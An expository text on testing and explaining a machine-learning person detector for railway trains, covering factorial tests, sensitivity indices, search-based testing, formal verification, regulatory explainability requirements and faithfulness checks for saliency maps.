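Suppose the component misses 0.8% of people at night with a clean lens. The miss rate rises to 0.9% with dirt on 3% of the glass, 2% with dirt on 6%, 5% with dirt on 9%, 9% with dirt on 12%, and 15% with dirt on 15%. The component exceeds the 1% limit somewhere between 3 and 6% dirt, and the team can narrow this down by testing at 4 and 5%. After further encounters have confirmed the 0.9% miss rate, the railway could permit night use with up to 3% dirt and set the runtime monitor to that value.

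Each step needs its own set of results, so sweeps are most useful for factors that the railway can measure or control in service. A sweep varies one factor while the others stay fixed, and the breaking point would be different by day. A component that passes at the worst level may also still fail at a milder one. For example, a small smear in the middle of the glass may hide a person who would be visible with a larger smear near the edge.

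### Testing factors together

Many test plans change one factor at a time from a normal starting point. Here the team would test a clean lens by day, then a dirty lens by day, then a clean lens at night. All three measured rates are below 1%. Dirt adds 0.5 percentage points and darkness adds 0.4, so for a dirty lens at night the team would predict

0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.3%.

The measured rate is 6%. The remaining 4.7 points are the interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when both factors are present:

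6.0 − 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 4.7 points.

A factorial test includes every combination of the chosen levels, so it can measure this interaction. With 1,000 encounters per cell, the 95% interval for the interaction is about 3.0 to 6.4 points, far enough from zero that chance is an unlikely cause. The test does not show why the interaction occurs. If the engineers suspect scattered lamplight, they can repeat the night test with the lamps off. Explanations of individual outputs can suggest other causes to test in the same way.

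Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, give a formal test for interactions. If two changes act independently, their success rates multiply, so a model that is right 90% of the time under one and 80% under the other should be right 72% of the time under both. For the railway component, the team also has to divide by the success rate in normal conditions, to avoid counting ordinary misses twice. The predicted success rate r is then 0.991 × 0.992 / 0.996 = 0.987, which again means a miss rate of 1.3%. The team compares this with the measured rate r̂ over N encounters:

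χ² = (r̂ − r)² / (r(1 − r)/N) = 0.047² / (0.987 × 0.013 / 1,000) ≈ 172.

If the factors were independent, a value above 3.84 would occur 5% of the time. For high success rates, the test requires N to be greater than 9r/(1 − r), which is about 683 here. The test does not account for sampling error in the prediction, which comes from three other samples, so the interval above is safer to use in close cases.

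A full factorial test of the railway component would need all 108 cells. Arif and colleagues sought to avoid running every combination. They tested five models, including a YOLOv11 detector on 1,000 street pictures. Three kinds of change, each with six levels including "no change", gave 216 combinations. They ran the 91 with at most two changes and trained a second model to predict the results for the other 125. More than 90% of the prediction errors were within 10 percentage points, although this figure includes the 91 combinations used to train the second model. An error of 10 points is too large to check a 1% limit, but such predictions could help a team choose what to test next.

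In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested every combination of changes on models that answer written questions about photographs. For each of 1,500 questions, they prepared 20 altered versions of the photograph (for example, with blur) and 20 of the question (for example, with typing errors), and tested all 400 pairs. Two models from the Qwen family failed under at least one pair on 26% and 29% of the questions they had answered correctly under each change alone, although fewer than 0.6% of the paired tests failed.

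Those failures were concentrated on particular questions. If they had been scattered at random, they would have affected more than 80% of the questions. A railway team can look for the same pattern by testing the component on each person in several conditions, since a few coats or postures may account for most of the misses.

Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 paired tests for each question:

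| Choice of tests | Share of the affected questions found, Qwen models |
|---|---|
| At random | 43 to 44% |
| Pairwise coverage | 53 to 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65 to 68% |
| Pairs on which other models had failed most | about 80% |

Pairwise coverage, the method behind the railway's nine cells, was better than random choice but missed nearly half of the affected questions, which supports adding combinations that engineers consider dangerous. Testing only the strongest changes also missed failures, since 11 to 14% of the questions that passed all 25 pairs at maximum strength failed under a weaker pair. Random variation explains little of this, because about 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers repeated the tests. The researchers also reviewed 71 failures by hand and judged 57 to be valid.

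The last row suggests that a supplier replacing a model should first test the conditions in which the old model failed. This makes sense mainly when records of those failures already exist, because creating such records from other models took 327,000 to 420,000 runs.

### Dividing the variation among factors

With many factors, a table of combinations becomes too long to read. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, summarise it by dividing the variation in the result among the factors and their interactions. The first-order index of factor i is

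S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the miss rate and E[Y | X_i] is its average at a given level of the factor. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) interprets this as the expected reduction in variance if the factor were held constant. A second measure, the total index, adds every interaction that involves the factor.

If we treat the four railway cells as equally common, the average miss rate is 0.65% by day and 3.4% at night. The variance of these two averages is 1.89, and the variance of all four rates is 5.30, so the index for light is 1.89/5.30 = 0.36. The index for dirt is 0.38, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.26. The total indices are 0.62 for light and 0.64 for dirt. They add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

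These shares depend on how often each condition occurs. If 30% of encounters happen at night and 5% with a dirty lens, independently of each other, the interaction's share rises to 0.46 and light's falls to 0.18. A report of Sobol indices should therefore state the assumed frequencies.

In *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a classifier that checks brand emblems in BMW's factories. They took 100 photographs while varying the emblem's rotation and the brightness of the light. They fitted a polynomial to the classifier's outputs and calculated the indices from its coefficients. Brightness had an index of 0.229, rotation 0.368 and their interaction 0.403, so the interaction mattered more than either factor alone. The polynomial was a rough fit, with a relative error of 0.23.

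For a classifier of weld defects, Bahr and colleagues altered one picture in 1,000 ways and got a closer fit, with an error of 0.057. Tilt had the largest index, at 0.37. They acknowledge that the ranking may differ for other welds, since all 1,000 versions came from the same picture.

A factor with a high index can still have a small effect. *Cardiovascular function changes following lung resection* (2025), which used a computer model of the heart, notes that a factor can explain most of a very small variation. Calculating the indices without a fitted polynomial can require many sets of inputs, and that study used 3,670,016. The usual calculation assumes that the factors vary independently, which is doubtful for snow and darkness on a winter line. For two factors with two levels each, the table of miss rates is easier to understand. The indices are worth calculating when a team has perhaps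 five or more adjustable factors and needs to decide which to study in detail.

### Searching for the worst case

A guided search chooses new conditions as it runs, whereas all the methods so far use conditions that somebody chose in advance. The search tests some scenes, scores how close each came to a failure, and creates new scenes by changing or combining the worst ones. For the railway component, the score could be based on the detection score, because a result of "found" or "missed" doesn't show how close the component came to missing a person. A scene in which the component only just detects a person is a good starting point for the next one.

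Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, tried this on models that answer questions about a camera picture of a car's interior. Their rendered scenes varied 19 features, including the light, the driver's build, the seat belt, luggage and a child seat. In this table, a severe failure means a weighted score of 0.8 or less, which takes, for example, two wrong answers about safety-related features:

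| Model | Scenes per run, guided / random | At least one wrong answer, guided / random | Severe failure, guided / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW prototype | 490 / 478 | 66.5% / 37.2% | 20.8% / 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 607 / 570 | 61.7% / 30.0% | 14.2% / 2.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 563 / 538 | 60.0% / 38.2% | 15.2% / 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 607 / 560 | 88.2% / 71.7% | 10.5% / 1.8% |

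Guided search helped most with severe failures, which random testing seldom found. It had no advantage in finding wrong answers from MoonDream2, a small model that got at least one answer wrong in every scene with either method. Guided search is therefore most useful late in development, when ordinary tests find few failures.

These percentages are not failure rates for real cars, because the search deliberately produces difficult scenes. A search can show that a particular failure exists and give the supplier a scene in which to study it, but finding no failures does not show that the component is safe, since the program may have searched the wrong region.

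Producing scenes takes the most computation, and a team can reduce it by combining simulators. *SimFusion* (2026) tested whole automated driving systems with both low-compute and high-compute simulators, and found on average 2.1 times as many failures as with the high-compute one alone.

### Proving limits on the network's output

A formal proof covers every picture in a defined set, whereas even a guided search tries one picture at a time. The set might be all versions of a photograph in which each pixel's brightness changes by up to 2%. A verification tool starts from the lowest and highest value of each pixel, calculates the range of every value in the network's first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. For example, if a unit calculates 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must be between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible detection score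 is above the threshold, no picture in the set can cause a miss.

The calculated ranges are often too wide. If two units both output a, their difference is always 0, but a tool that treats them separately calculates a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to be useful. Better tools track how values depend on the input and split the set of pictures into smaller parts. They finish with a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement), or no answer within the time available.

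*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 competing tools. The networks they tried to verify ranged from small collision-avoidance networks with five inputs to VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million trained parameters. The tools did not necessarily solve every problem. The organisers allowed up to six hours for a set of problems, which could mean 3.6 minutes per picture for a set of 100.

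*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) reports that two leading tools ran out of memory on networks that label every pixel of an image, because the networks were large and the proofs had to cover large changes. The researchers offered a probabilistic guarantee instead, which is weaker than a proof because it leaves a stated chance of error.

Proof tools also need a mathematical description of the condition. Established methods cover changes in pixel values and two-dimensional movements of the image, such as shifts and rotations. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) added changes in the camera's position and angle, mainly for flat objects such as traffic signs and runways. If the camera turns without changing position, their formula also works for scenes with depth, so a railway could use it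 to model some camera vibration. The method does not cover snow or lens flare, which they describe as more complex changes.

Engineers sometimes replace a condition that is too complicated to analyze with a simpler approximation. In *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, the proof tools couldn't handle the manufacturer's formula for blur, so the researchers trained a small network with four adjustable parameters to imitate the blur and connected it to the detector. They considered the imitation's error negligible compared with the sensor's noise, but strictly speaking, the proof applies only to the imitated blur.

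A proof about one photograph also doesn't cover the next person on the track, and even a thousand such proofs cover only a sample of people and places. Ladner and colleagues add that many tools assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so a case very close to the limit can give a different result. Converting the model for the cab computer changes the rounding, so the supplier should prove the property for the converted model.

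ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A draft specification from ISO/IEC (2025) lists it among standards that recommend these methods for certain safety-critical systems, and describes the methods as a complement to testing. For a small network with a few numerical inputs, a formal proof can be well worth the work. For the railway detector, the team would probably learn more by spending the same money on real encounters at night with a dirty lens, because nobody has a complete mathematical description of that condition.

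### Errors in reading the results

When factors vary together in the recordings, analysts can attribute misses to the wrong one. For example, if crews clean the lens each morning, it might be clean in 900 of 1,000 recorded encounters by day and dirty in 800 of 1,000 at night. With the miss rates above, the component would miss about 0.5% of people by day and 5% at night. The railway might buy stronger headlights, although cleaning the lens before dark would reduce the night rate to 0.8%.

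The team can separate the effect of a dirty lens from the effect of low light by comparing clean and dirty lenses at the same light level. If every night recording had a dirty lens, no calculation could separate the two effects, and the team would have to make night recordings with a clean lens.

A search can also find failures that could never occur. Changing features freely may put a suitcase and a child in the same seat, so Sorokin and Friedl checked for conflicts after every change. They also rebuilt 53 scenes in a real car. The lighter BMW prototype's results in the car agreed with its results on the rendered pictures for 89% of the features. The scenes included both passes and failures, and agreement could be lower for failures alone, because a search for low scores also tends to find flaws in the rendering.

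Before the search begins, the railway should write down which scenes count as possible. Otherwise a supplier who needs the component to pass will be tempted to call every inconvenient failure unrealistic. A possible scene outside the ODD is still useful because it identifies a condition for the runtime monitor to detect.

The last error comes from using the same test set too often, even if the supplier never trains on its pictures. Suppose the supplier builds 20 versions of the component, each with a true miss rate of 1%. Each version has a 5% chance of passing the test of 299 encounters without a miss. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

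1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Versions tested on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance is lower than 64% but still above 5%. If the supplier chooses the version that passes, it has in effect used the test pictures as validation data.

Using failures found by a sweep or a search to repair the component has the same effect, so the railway should keep the pictures it uses for acceptance testing away from the developers.

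## Stating what must be explained, and to whom

The railway can learn from miss rates where the component fails, but not why it raised a particular alarm. A reply from the supplier that the component is "easy to explain" would be too vague to test, as is "The driver must understand the alarm". To turn the supplier's promise into a requirement, the railway and the supplier have to specify who will read the explanation, what question it must answer, how much time the reader has, and what the reader will do with the answer.

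EASA's *Concept Paper* defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with the right detail and at the right time. EASA identifies four groups who need it: developers, certification authorities, people who work with the system (such as pilots), and people who analyze its behaviour afterwards (such as accident investigators).

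It then divides explainability by audience. Developers, authorities and investigators want a detailed view of the system's inner workings, which EASA calls development and post-operations explainability. Pilots and other end users need operational explainability, meaning information suited to their task. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA keeps this division there.

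### Four readers on the railway

The railway has the same four readers. These requirements are illustrative, as are the other railway numbers in this section:

| Reader and purpose | Question | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, to repair faults | Which features of a picture cause wrong outputs? | The supplier trains ten versions of the model and plants a shortcut in five. With one working day per version, an engineer who does not know which are faulty must sort at least nine correctly and name at least four of the shortcuts. |
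| Assessor, to judge the evidence | Does the component respond to people in every tested condition? | The assessor picks 50 detections at random from each of the nine cells. In at least 95% of these 450 cases, most of the highlighted area must lie on the person. The assessor must be able to reproduce the maps within ten working days. |
| Driver, to decide whether to keep braking | What set off the alarm? | In a simulator, drivers must say within two seconds whether the mark is on a person. They must be right in at least 90% of trials and may dismiss fewer than 1% of the people. |
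| Investigator, to prevent another accident | What did the component receive and report, and what did the driver see? | Within five working days, and using only the train's recordings and the archived model, an investigator must reconstruct the last 60 seconds before the accident and reproduce the component's outputs. |

The developer's test includes five sound versions because an engineer who is looking for a shortcut can find one in almost any map. Someone guessing would sort at least nine of the ten versions correctly only about 1% of the time. A planted shortcut, such as a lamp in every training picture with a person, is probably easier to find than a natural one, so passing this test is a minimum requirement. EASA wants explanations for developers to clarify how the input relates to the output, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour.

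The assessor chooses the pictures because a supplier would be tempted to submit those with the neatest maps. EASA considers explanations impractical without confidence in the component's performance, so the assessor should check the miss rates before the maps. A component that misses 6% of people at night with a dirty lens fails the first check, even if its maps look sensible.

The driver's time limit depends on the braking procedure. At 120 km/h, a train covers about 33 metres a second. If the train needs 600 metres to stop and the component reports a person at 800 metres, the driver has six seconds before having to brake, but none if the first report comes at 600 metres. EASA notes that an explanation during a time-critical situation may bring no benefit and can come afterwards. The railway could therefore tell drivers to brake at every alarm and then use the mark to decide whether to release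 the brakes. The two-second limit would then keep unnecessary braking short.

The simulator has to show people and plastic bags in random order, since a driver who always answered "person" would otherwise pass. The limit on how often drivers dismiss a real person needs as much evidence as the 1% limit on misses, which means at least 299 independent trials that show a person, all without a mistake. Training also helps, because drivers who have learned that wet tarpaulins cause false alarms will interpret a mark faster. EASA calls such knowledge latent explainability.

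EASA would probably not require the mark if the alarm were an aviation product. For AI that only improves a person's perception (Level 1A), EASA relies on existing rules for designing displays and asks for no special operational explanations. One of its examples, a cockpit system that improves the detection of other aircraft, is similar to the railway alarm. The railway therefore has to justify the mark by its drivers' needs. However, EASA expects developers and investigators to need explanations at every level.

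For the investigator, the worst case is an accident in which the component failed to detect a person. It raised no alarm, so there is no explanation, and a recorder that saves only alarms would contain nothing about the accident. The train therefore has to record every picture, which at 30 a second means 1,800 for the last minute. EASA expects recording to start automatically and to preserve the sequence of inputs and outputs. Investigators should also be able to tell when communication between the system and its user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. In aviation, official safety investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to assign responsibility.

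### What standards, law and a defence ministry ask for

The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. By this definition, the railway component could be explainable to its developer but not to the driver, so a contract that requires explainability is incomplete unless it specifies the audience.

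The specification lists ten groups of stakeholders, including data providers, system integrators, auditors and AI subjects, who are the people a system affects. On the railway, AI subjects include a person on the track, who cannot use an explanation in time but whose family may want one later. ISO/IEC classifies explanation needs by the audience's expertise and by the scope, completeness and depth of the information. It also lists forms of explanation, such as numbers, pictures, text and examples. A buyer can use these headings as a checklist, then add the time limit and pass mark for its own case.

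The EU's AI Act deals with explanations mainly in two articles on high-risk systems, whose duties do not apply yet. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where applicable, the features that help explain an output.

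Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The provider must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. In the railway example, the company is the deployer and the driver oversees the alarm. A good manual may satisfy much of Article 13. For Article 14, the supplier would also want evidence that drivers interpret alarms correctly, such as results from the simulator trials.

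Neither article demands an interpretable model or gives a time limit, and a separate article covers the logs that an investigator would need.

Japan's defence ministry (防衛省), in *ＡＩ技術の適用方法の具体化に関する研究に係る説明書* (2026), invited companies to propose research on uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside its next fighter. The reference budget is about 602 million yen, and results are due by March 2029. The aircraft must continue to act sensibly when bad weather or jamming cuts off their instructions. They must also be able to explain the basis of their judgements to a pilot, through questions and answers in ordinary language. The request does not set a measure of success.

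The ministry acknowledges that conventional machine learning makes it hard to present such reasons in a form people understand, and that the outputs may contain false information. Its call sets no time limit for an answer and no test of whether the answer is true, and none of the selection criteria deals specifically with explanations. When jamming cuts the connection and forces the aircraft to decide alone, the pilot may also be unable to ask it anything until later. A useful requirement would therefore separate the short answer a pilot needs in flight from the record somebody examines after landing.

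### Where practitioners rank explainability

*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya et al., 2026) lists 30 quality attributes, in seven categories, that developers can test on a component alone. Lewis and colleagues started with 163 attributes from three international standards and two earlier studies, merged duplicates, and removed attributes that only make sense for a whole system.

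Lewis and colleagues define explainability as a component's capability to provide information that can explain its outputs in human terms. They define interpretability as the capability to be transparent in execution and produce information about the relationship between inputs and outputs. Their definition of explainability does not specify an audience, so a railway that adopted it would still have to name one.

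In August and September 2025, the researchers surveyed invited practitioners from a government technology transition centre, a software research institute and a large industrial organisation, and received 22 complete responses. Participants first described in their own words what they test or should test, most often naming properties related to prediction quality, especially accuracy. They then rated all 30 attributes for importance and for difficulty of testing, each on a five-point scale.

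Explainability was among the five least important attributes, along with portability and reusability. Reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness ranked highest. Explainability and interpretability were also among the five hardest attributes to test. Lewis and colleagues suggest that research has not yet produced effective ways to test them.

With so few participants, a handful of different answers could have changed the ranking. More than half of the participants knew nothing about quality attributes or had only read about them. The ratings also applied to learned components in general, and a developer of shopping recommendations may reasonably care less about explanations than an accident investigator does. The survey is therefore weak evidence that explanations are unimportant for a railway alarm. It is better evidence of the risk that a supplier's team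 will consider an explanation requirement unimportant and hard to test, and leave it until last.

### Interpretable models or post hoc explanations

Once the readers' needs are clear, the supplier has to choose between a model that people can follow directly and a complex model with a separate method to explain it. Suppose the railway also wants to predict which track switches will freeze. An interpretable model might give a switch two points if the temperature is below −5 °C, one if its heater is over ten years old and one if nobody has greased it for 30 days. Staff inspect any switch with three points or more. A technician can check each result by hand and see that replacing an old heater would lower the score.

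Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and people could use it instead. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If an explanation method were wrong for one railway alarm in ten, a driver who received 20 alarms would see about two misleading explanations and could not tell which they were.

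Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. She reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as temperature or age. For example, on data from Florida, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

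Decisions based on camera images are harder to explain, because a single pixel has no meaning that a person could use in a rule. The usual post hoc explanation is a map of the regions that influenced the output. Rudin criticises these maps because they do not show how the network used those regions. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly the same, although the picture contains only a dog. Similarly, a map that highlights a child's coat does not show whether the railway component responded to the child's shape or to a reflective strip.

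Her alternative for images is a network that compares parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures. It could explain an alarm by showing that one region resembles the legs of a person in a particular training picture. However, *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), by Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues, found that the network's measure of similarity can differ from human judgment. Changes too small for people to notice could make such a network match parts that look nothing alike. An assessor would therefore have to test these explanations too, even though they are part of the model.

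Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questions whether simple kinds of model are always easy to understand. It argues that a linear model, which multiplies inputs by weights and adds them up, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network if the linear model has thousands of inputs or obscure ones. The freezing model is clear because it has three familiar conditions. If it had 3,000, a technician could still check the sum but would struggle to say why a switch was at risk.

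Rudin's point that post hoc explanations are sometimes wrong also matters less for a developer than for the driver. A developer who sees a suspicious map can cover the highlighted lamp, run the picture again and discover the mistake in an hour, while the driver has no chance to check. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for decisions that people make immediately based on an explanation, and weaker for explanations that only suggest what to test next.

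For the railway, a mixed design seems sensible. A neural network finds people in the picture, and a short written rule determines whether a detected person is close enough to the track to justify an alarm. Anyone can follow the rule, so only the detection needs a post hoc explanation. For the freezing switches, where the inputs are already meaningful, the supplier should have to show that a complex model is substantially more accurate than a simple one before the railway accepts it.

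### Can performance tests replace explanations?

Some people would drop the explanation and test the component more thoroughly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, relying on evidence that it did. London argues that for many medical systems, carefully verifying accuracy is likewise more important than explaining each output.

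A version of this position exists in aviation. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) report in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* on a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company. They argue that a statistical analysis of how a network performs on new data gives the probabilities of its different failures, and that this is itself an explanation of the system's correctness. They also warn that explanation methods can create false confidence if engineers apply them blindly.

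This is persuasive about how often the component fails. A test of 628 independent encounters with at most two misses can demonstrate a miss rate below 1%, which no collection of maps could do. If the railway could have only one of the two kinds of evidence before running any trains, it should choose the encounters.

But the result applies only to conditions like those in the test, which someone had to think of beforehand. Cima and colleagues call an incomplete description of the operating conditions one of the most common pitfalls in practice. They repeat a story, which they call folklore, about a tank detector that relied only on the time of day. It would have scored excellently on a test set with the same pattern as its training pictures. In their own example, an aircraft detector reported a traffic cone as a helicopter. Few engineers would have included traffic cones in its ODD, but its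 training pictures included helicopters whose rotors rest on a roughly cone-shaped part.

The railway could make the same kind of mistake with clothing, which is not a factor in its test plan. Suppose everyone in the night pictures is a track worker in a reflective jacket. The component could pass every night cell by detecting the reflective strips and then miss a trespasser in a dark coat. If the maps highlight the strips instead of the people, an engineer has a reason to add clothing to the plan and stage new encounters. Those encounters, rather than the maps, would show whether the component depends on the jackets.

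Defenders of testing can reply that explanations have the same limitation. Most methods explain the component's response to existing pictures, so a map made from a picture of a track worker does not show how the component would respond to a trespasser. Cima and colleagues describe one partial exception, in which software generates new images that the network responds to especially strongly. Such images might reveal that a helicopter detector relies on a manufacturer's logo. But the software can generate any number of images, and engineers may notice only those that confirm their suspicions.

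Cima and colleagues therefore recommend using explanations as another kind of test. Engineers start by assuming that the model uses the data in a way that does not match its operating conditions, and drop that assumption only after gathering enough evidence against it. This puts the burden of proof on the supplier, which seems right for an alarm that protects lives.

The fewer false alarms the component gives, the less drivers need the mark. Suppose the company's trains run for 100,000 hours a year, encounter 20 people on the track, and have one false alarm per 1,000 hours. That would mean 100 false alarms and about 20 real ones a year. Five alarms in six would be false, and drivers would have good reason to want the mark. With only one false alarm a year, the company could tell drivers to stop at every alarm, and the mark would matter much less. The investigator would still need the recordings,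 because even a very low miss rate does not explain why the component missed a particular person.

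## Testing whether explanations are faithful and understood

The mark on the driver's display is useful only if it shows what set off the alarm and if drivers make better decisions with it. These conditions need separate tests. The railway's assessor checks that the mark usually lies on a person, which establishes neither condition.

Suppose the component responds to a platform lamp, but the explanation method wrongly highlights the person standing beside it (all the railway numbers and cases in this section are illustrative). The highlight looks sensible even though both the component and the explanation are wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that judging by appearance leads to the right conclusion only when the model and the explanation are both correct. An odd-looking highlight is ambiguous too, because either the model or the explanation may be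 at fault.

Explanations therefore need tests that do not depend on how they look. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications on automatic tests of this kind and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The field has no agreed standard, so the railway and its supplier have to choose their own tests and limits.

### Four kinds of explanation

Some methods calculate a heat map (a map of the influential regions) from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a common method, produces a coarser map because it applies gradients to the patterns that a late layer of the network has detected.

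Other methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. As *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) explains, RISE hides random parts of a picture many times, runs the model on each version, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the score high. D-RISE, a variant for object detectors, also checks whether the detection stays in the same place. It would suit the railway component because it works on a converted model whose internal values can't be accessed. But it needs many runs for each picture, so it is probably too slow to use in the cab.

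A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. SHAP, the best-known method, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the effect of each. Suppose a model predicts the risk that a track switch will freeze. With typical values for temperature and heater age, the risk is 10%. With the actual temperature alone it is 30%, with the actual heater age alone it is 15%, and with both it is 55%. Temperature adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. Heater age adds 5 or 25, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the 45 points between 10% and 55%.

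These numbers are easy to misread. If a technician replaced the heater with one of typical age, the predicted risk would fall from 55% to 30%, a drop of 25 points, not 15. Displays often show SHAP values as arrows. In *Artificial intelligence for detecting acute heart failure on chest CT*, red arrows mark features that raised the predicted likelihood of heart failure, blue arrows mark features that lowered it, and longer arrows mean larger contributions.

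An example-based explanation shows training pictures that resemble the new picture. The software usually finds them by comparing the network's internal values for the pictures. For example, the driver might see an alarm beside three stored pictures of crouching people.

A language model can also explain its answer in writing, either before giving it (a chain of thought) or afterwards. It generates the explanation word by word, like any other text, and this process does not guarantee that the explanation describes the calculation that produced the answer.

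### Covering the marked region

The most direct test of a heat map is to remove what it marks and see how much the component's confidence falls. Suppose the railway component reports a person with a confidence of 0.92. When the team covers the tenth of the picture that the map marks most strongly, the confidence falls to 0.31. When they cover a random tenth instead, it falls only to 0.85. The marked region mattered more to the component, since covering it lowered the confidence by 0.61, almost nine times the drop of 0.07 for the random region.

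The comparison with a random region is essential, because covering any part of a picture may lower the component's confidence. The random region should have the same shape as the marked one, and the team should average the results over perhaps 20 random positions. An explanation can still pass this comparison easily, since most random regions contain only gravel and sky. A harder comparison is to cover an equal area of something else the component could have used, such as the lamp beside the person. If the person is 600 metres away and only 28 pixels tall, a tenth of the picture is far too much to cover. The team would do better to cover an area about the size of the person, or to test the head, body and legs separately.

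A small drop in confidence can occur even when the map is correct. If the component can recognise people by their heads or by their legs, covering the head lowers its confidence only slightly, even though it used the head. Testers therefore also run the test in reverse. They start from an empty picture, restore the most strongly marked regions first, and watch how quickly the confidence recovers.

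Researchers usually cover the picture in steps, starting with the most important regions, and summarise the result as the area under the confidence curve. A lower area is better in this deletion test, because confidence should drop sharply as soon as the important regions are covered. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) instead removes the least important pixels first, at 128 levels up to 90% of the picture. Confidence should then stay high, so a higher area is better.

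#### Why covering a region creates an unfamiliar picture

The component's training images contain no black rectangles above the rails. If its confidence drops when one covers a person, the cause may be the person's absence or the unfamiliar rectangle. A mask that closely follows the person's outline can still reveal through its shape that somebody was there.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the filling matters. Their network classifies breast scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They compared seven explanation methods on 116 test scans by removing image patches in order of importance. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, for two of the methods and for a random order.

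| Order of removal | Black filling | Darkest value in the scan | White filling | Patch left out of the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

With black filling, the two best methods were barely distinguishable from a random order, and another method did slightly worse than random. The black value lay outside the range of any scan in the test set, so it probably disturbed the network wherever it appeared. The last column shows results when the network ignores the patch altogether, which avoids this problem. Both methods then clearly beat the random order. This is possible only with transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and calculate how they relate.

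The best method also depended on the test. Grad-CAM did better when patches were restored, while Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of removals. A supplier could therefore choose the test version that favours its method. The network was right for only 57% of the scans, so the ranking may differ for a stronger model, but the filling could affect the results of any masking test.

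Some maps show what the network responded to in general, and others show what counted towards one output. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three diagnoses, its area in the last column rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. An explanation of a railway alarm should therefore use the map for the "person" output. A general map could highlight a signal post because the component also detects signal posts.

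To reduce the problem of unfamiliar pictures, test teams can fill the gap with a blurred copy of the region, or with colours estimated from its surroundings plus some noise, as *What Pixels Are Enough?* does in a second version of its test. They can also require the map to beat a random region with every filling they try.

A better solution is to change the scene itself. *ConEx* (2026) uses FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds from which researchers can remove a beak, wing or tail. They measure how much each removal affects the model and compare this with the explanation. The railway can do the same in staged trials by photographing a volunteer in a dark coat with reflective strips, then in the same coat without them. If the map highlights the strips but the model's confidence stays the same without them, the map is wrong, and no artificial patch can have caused the result.

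### Replacing the trained weights with random numbers

A saliency map can look convincing even if it barely depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and made a new map after each step. A map that depends on the trained model should change substantially.

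In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it classified more than 95% of the training data correctly. It could only do this by memorising, because the labels were unrelated to the pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which draw crisp outlines, failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. A driver would probably prefer these outlines to a blurred Grad-CAM map, although they give little information about why the component raised the alarm.

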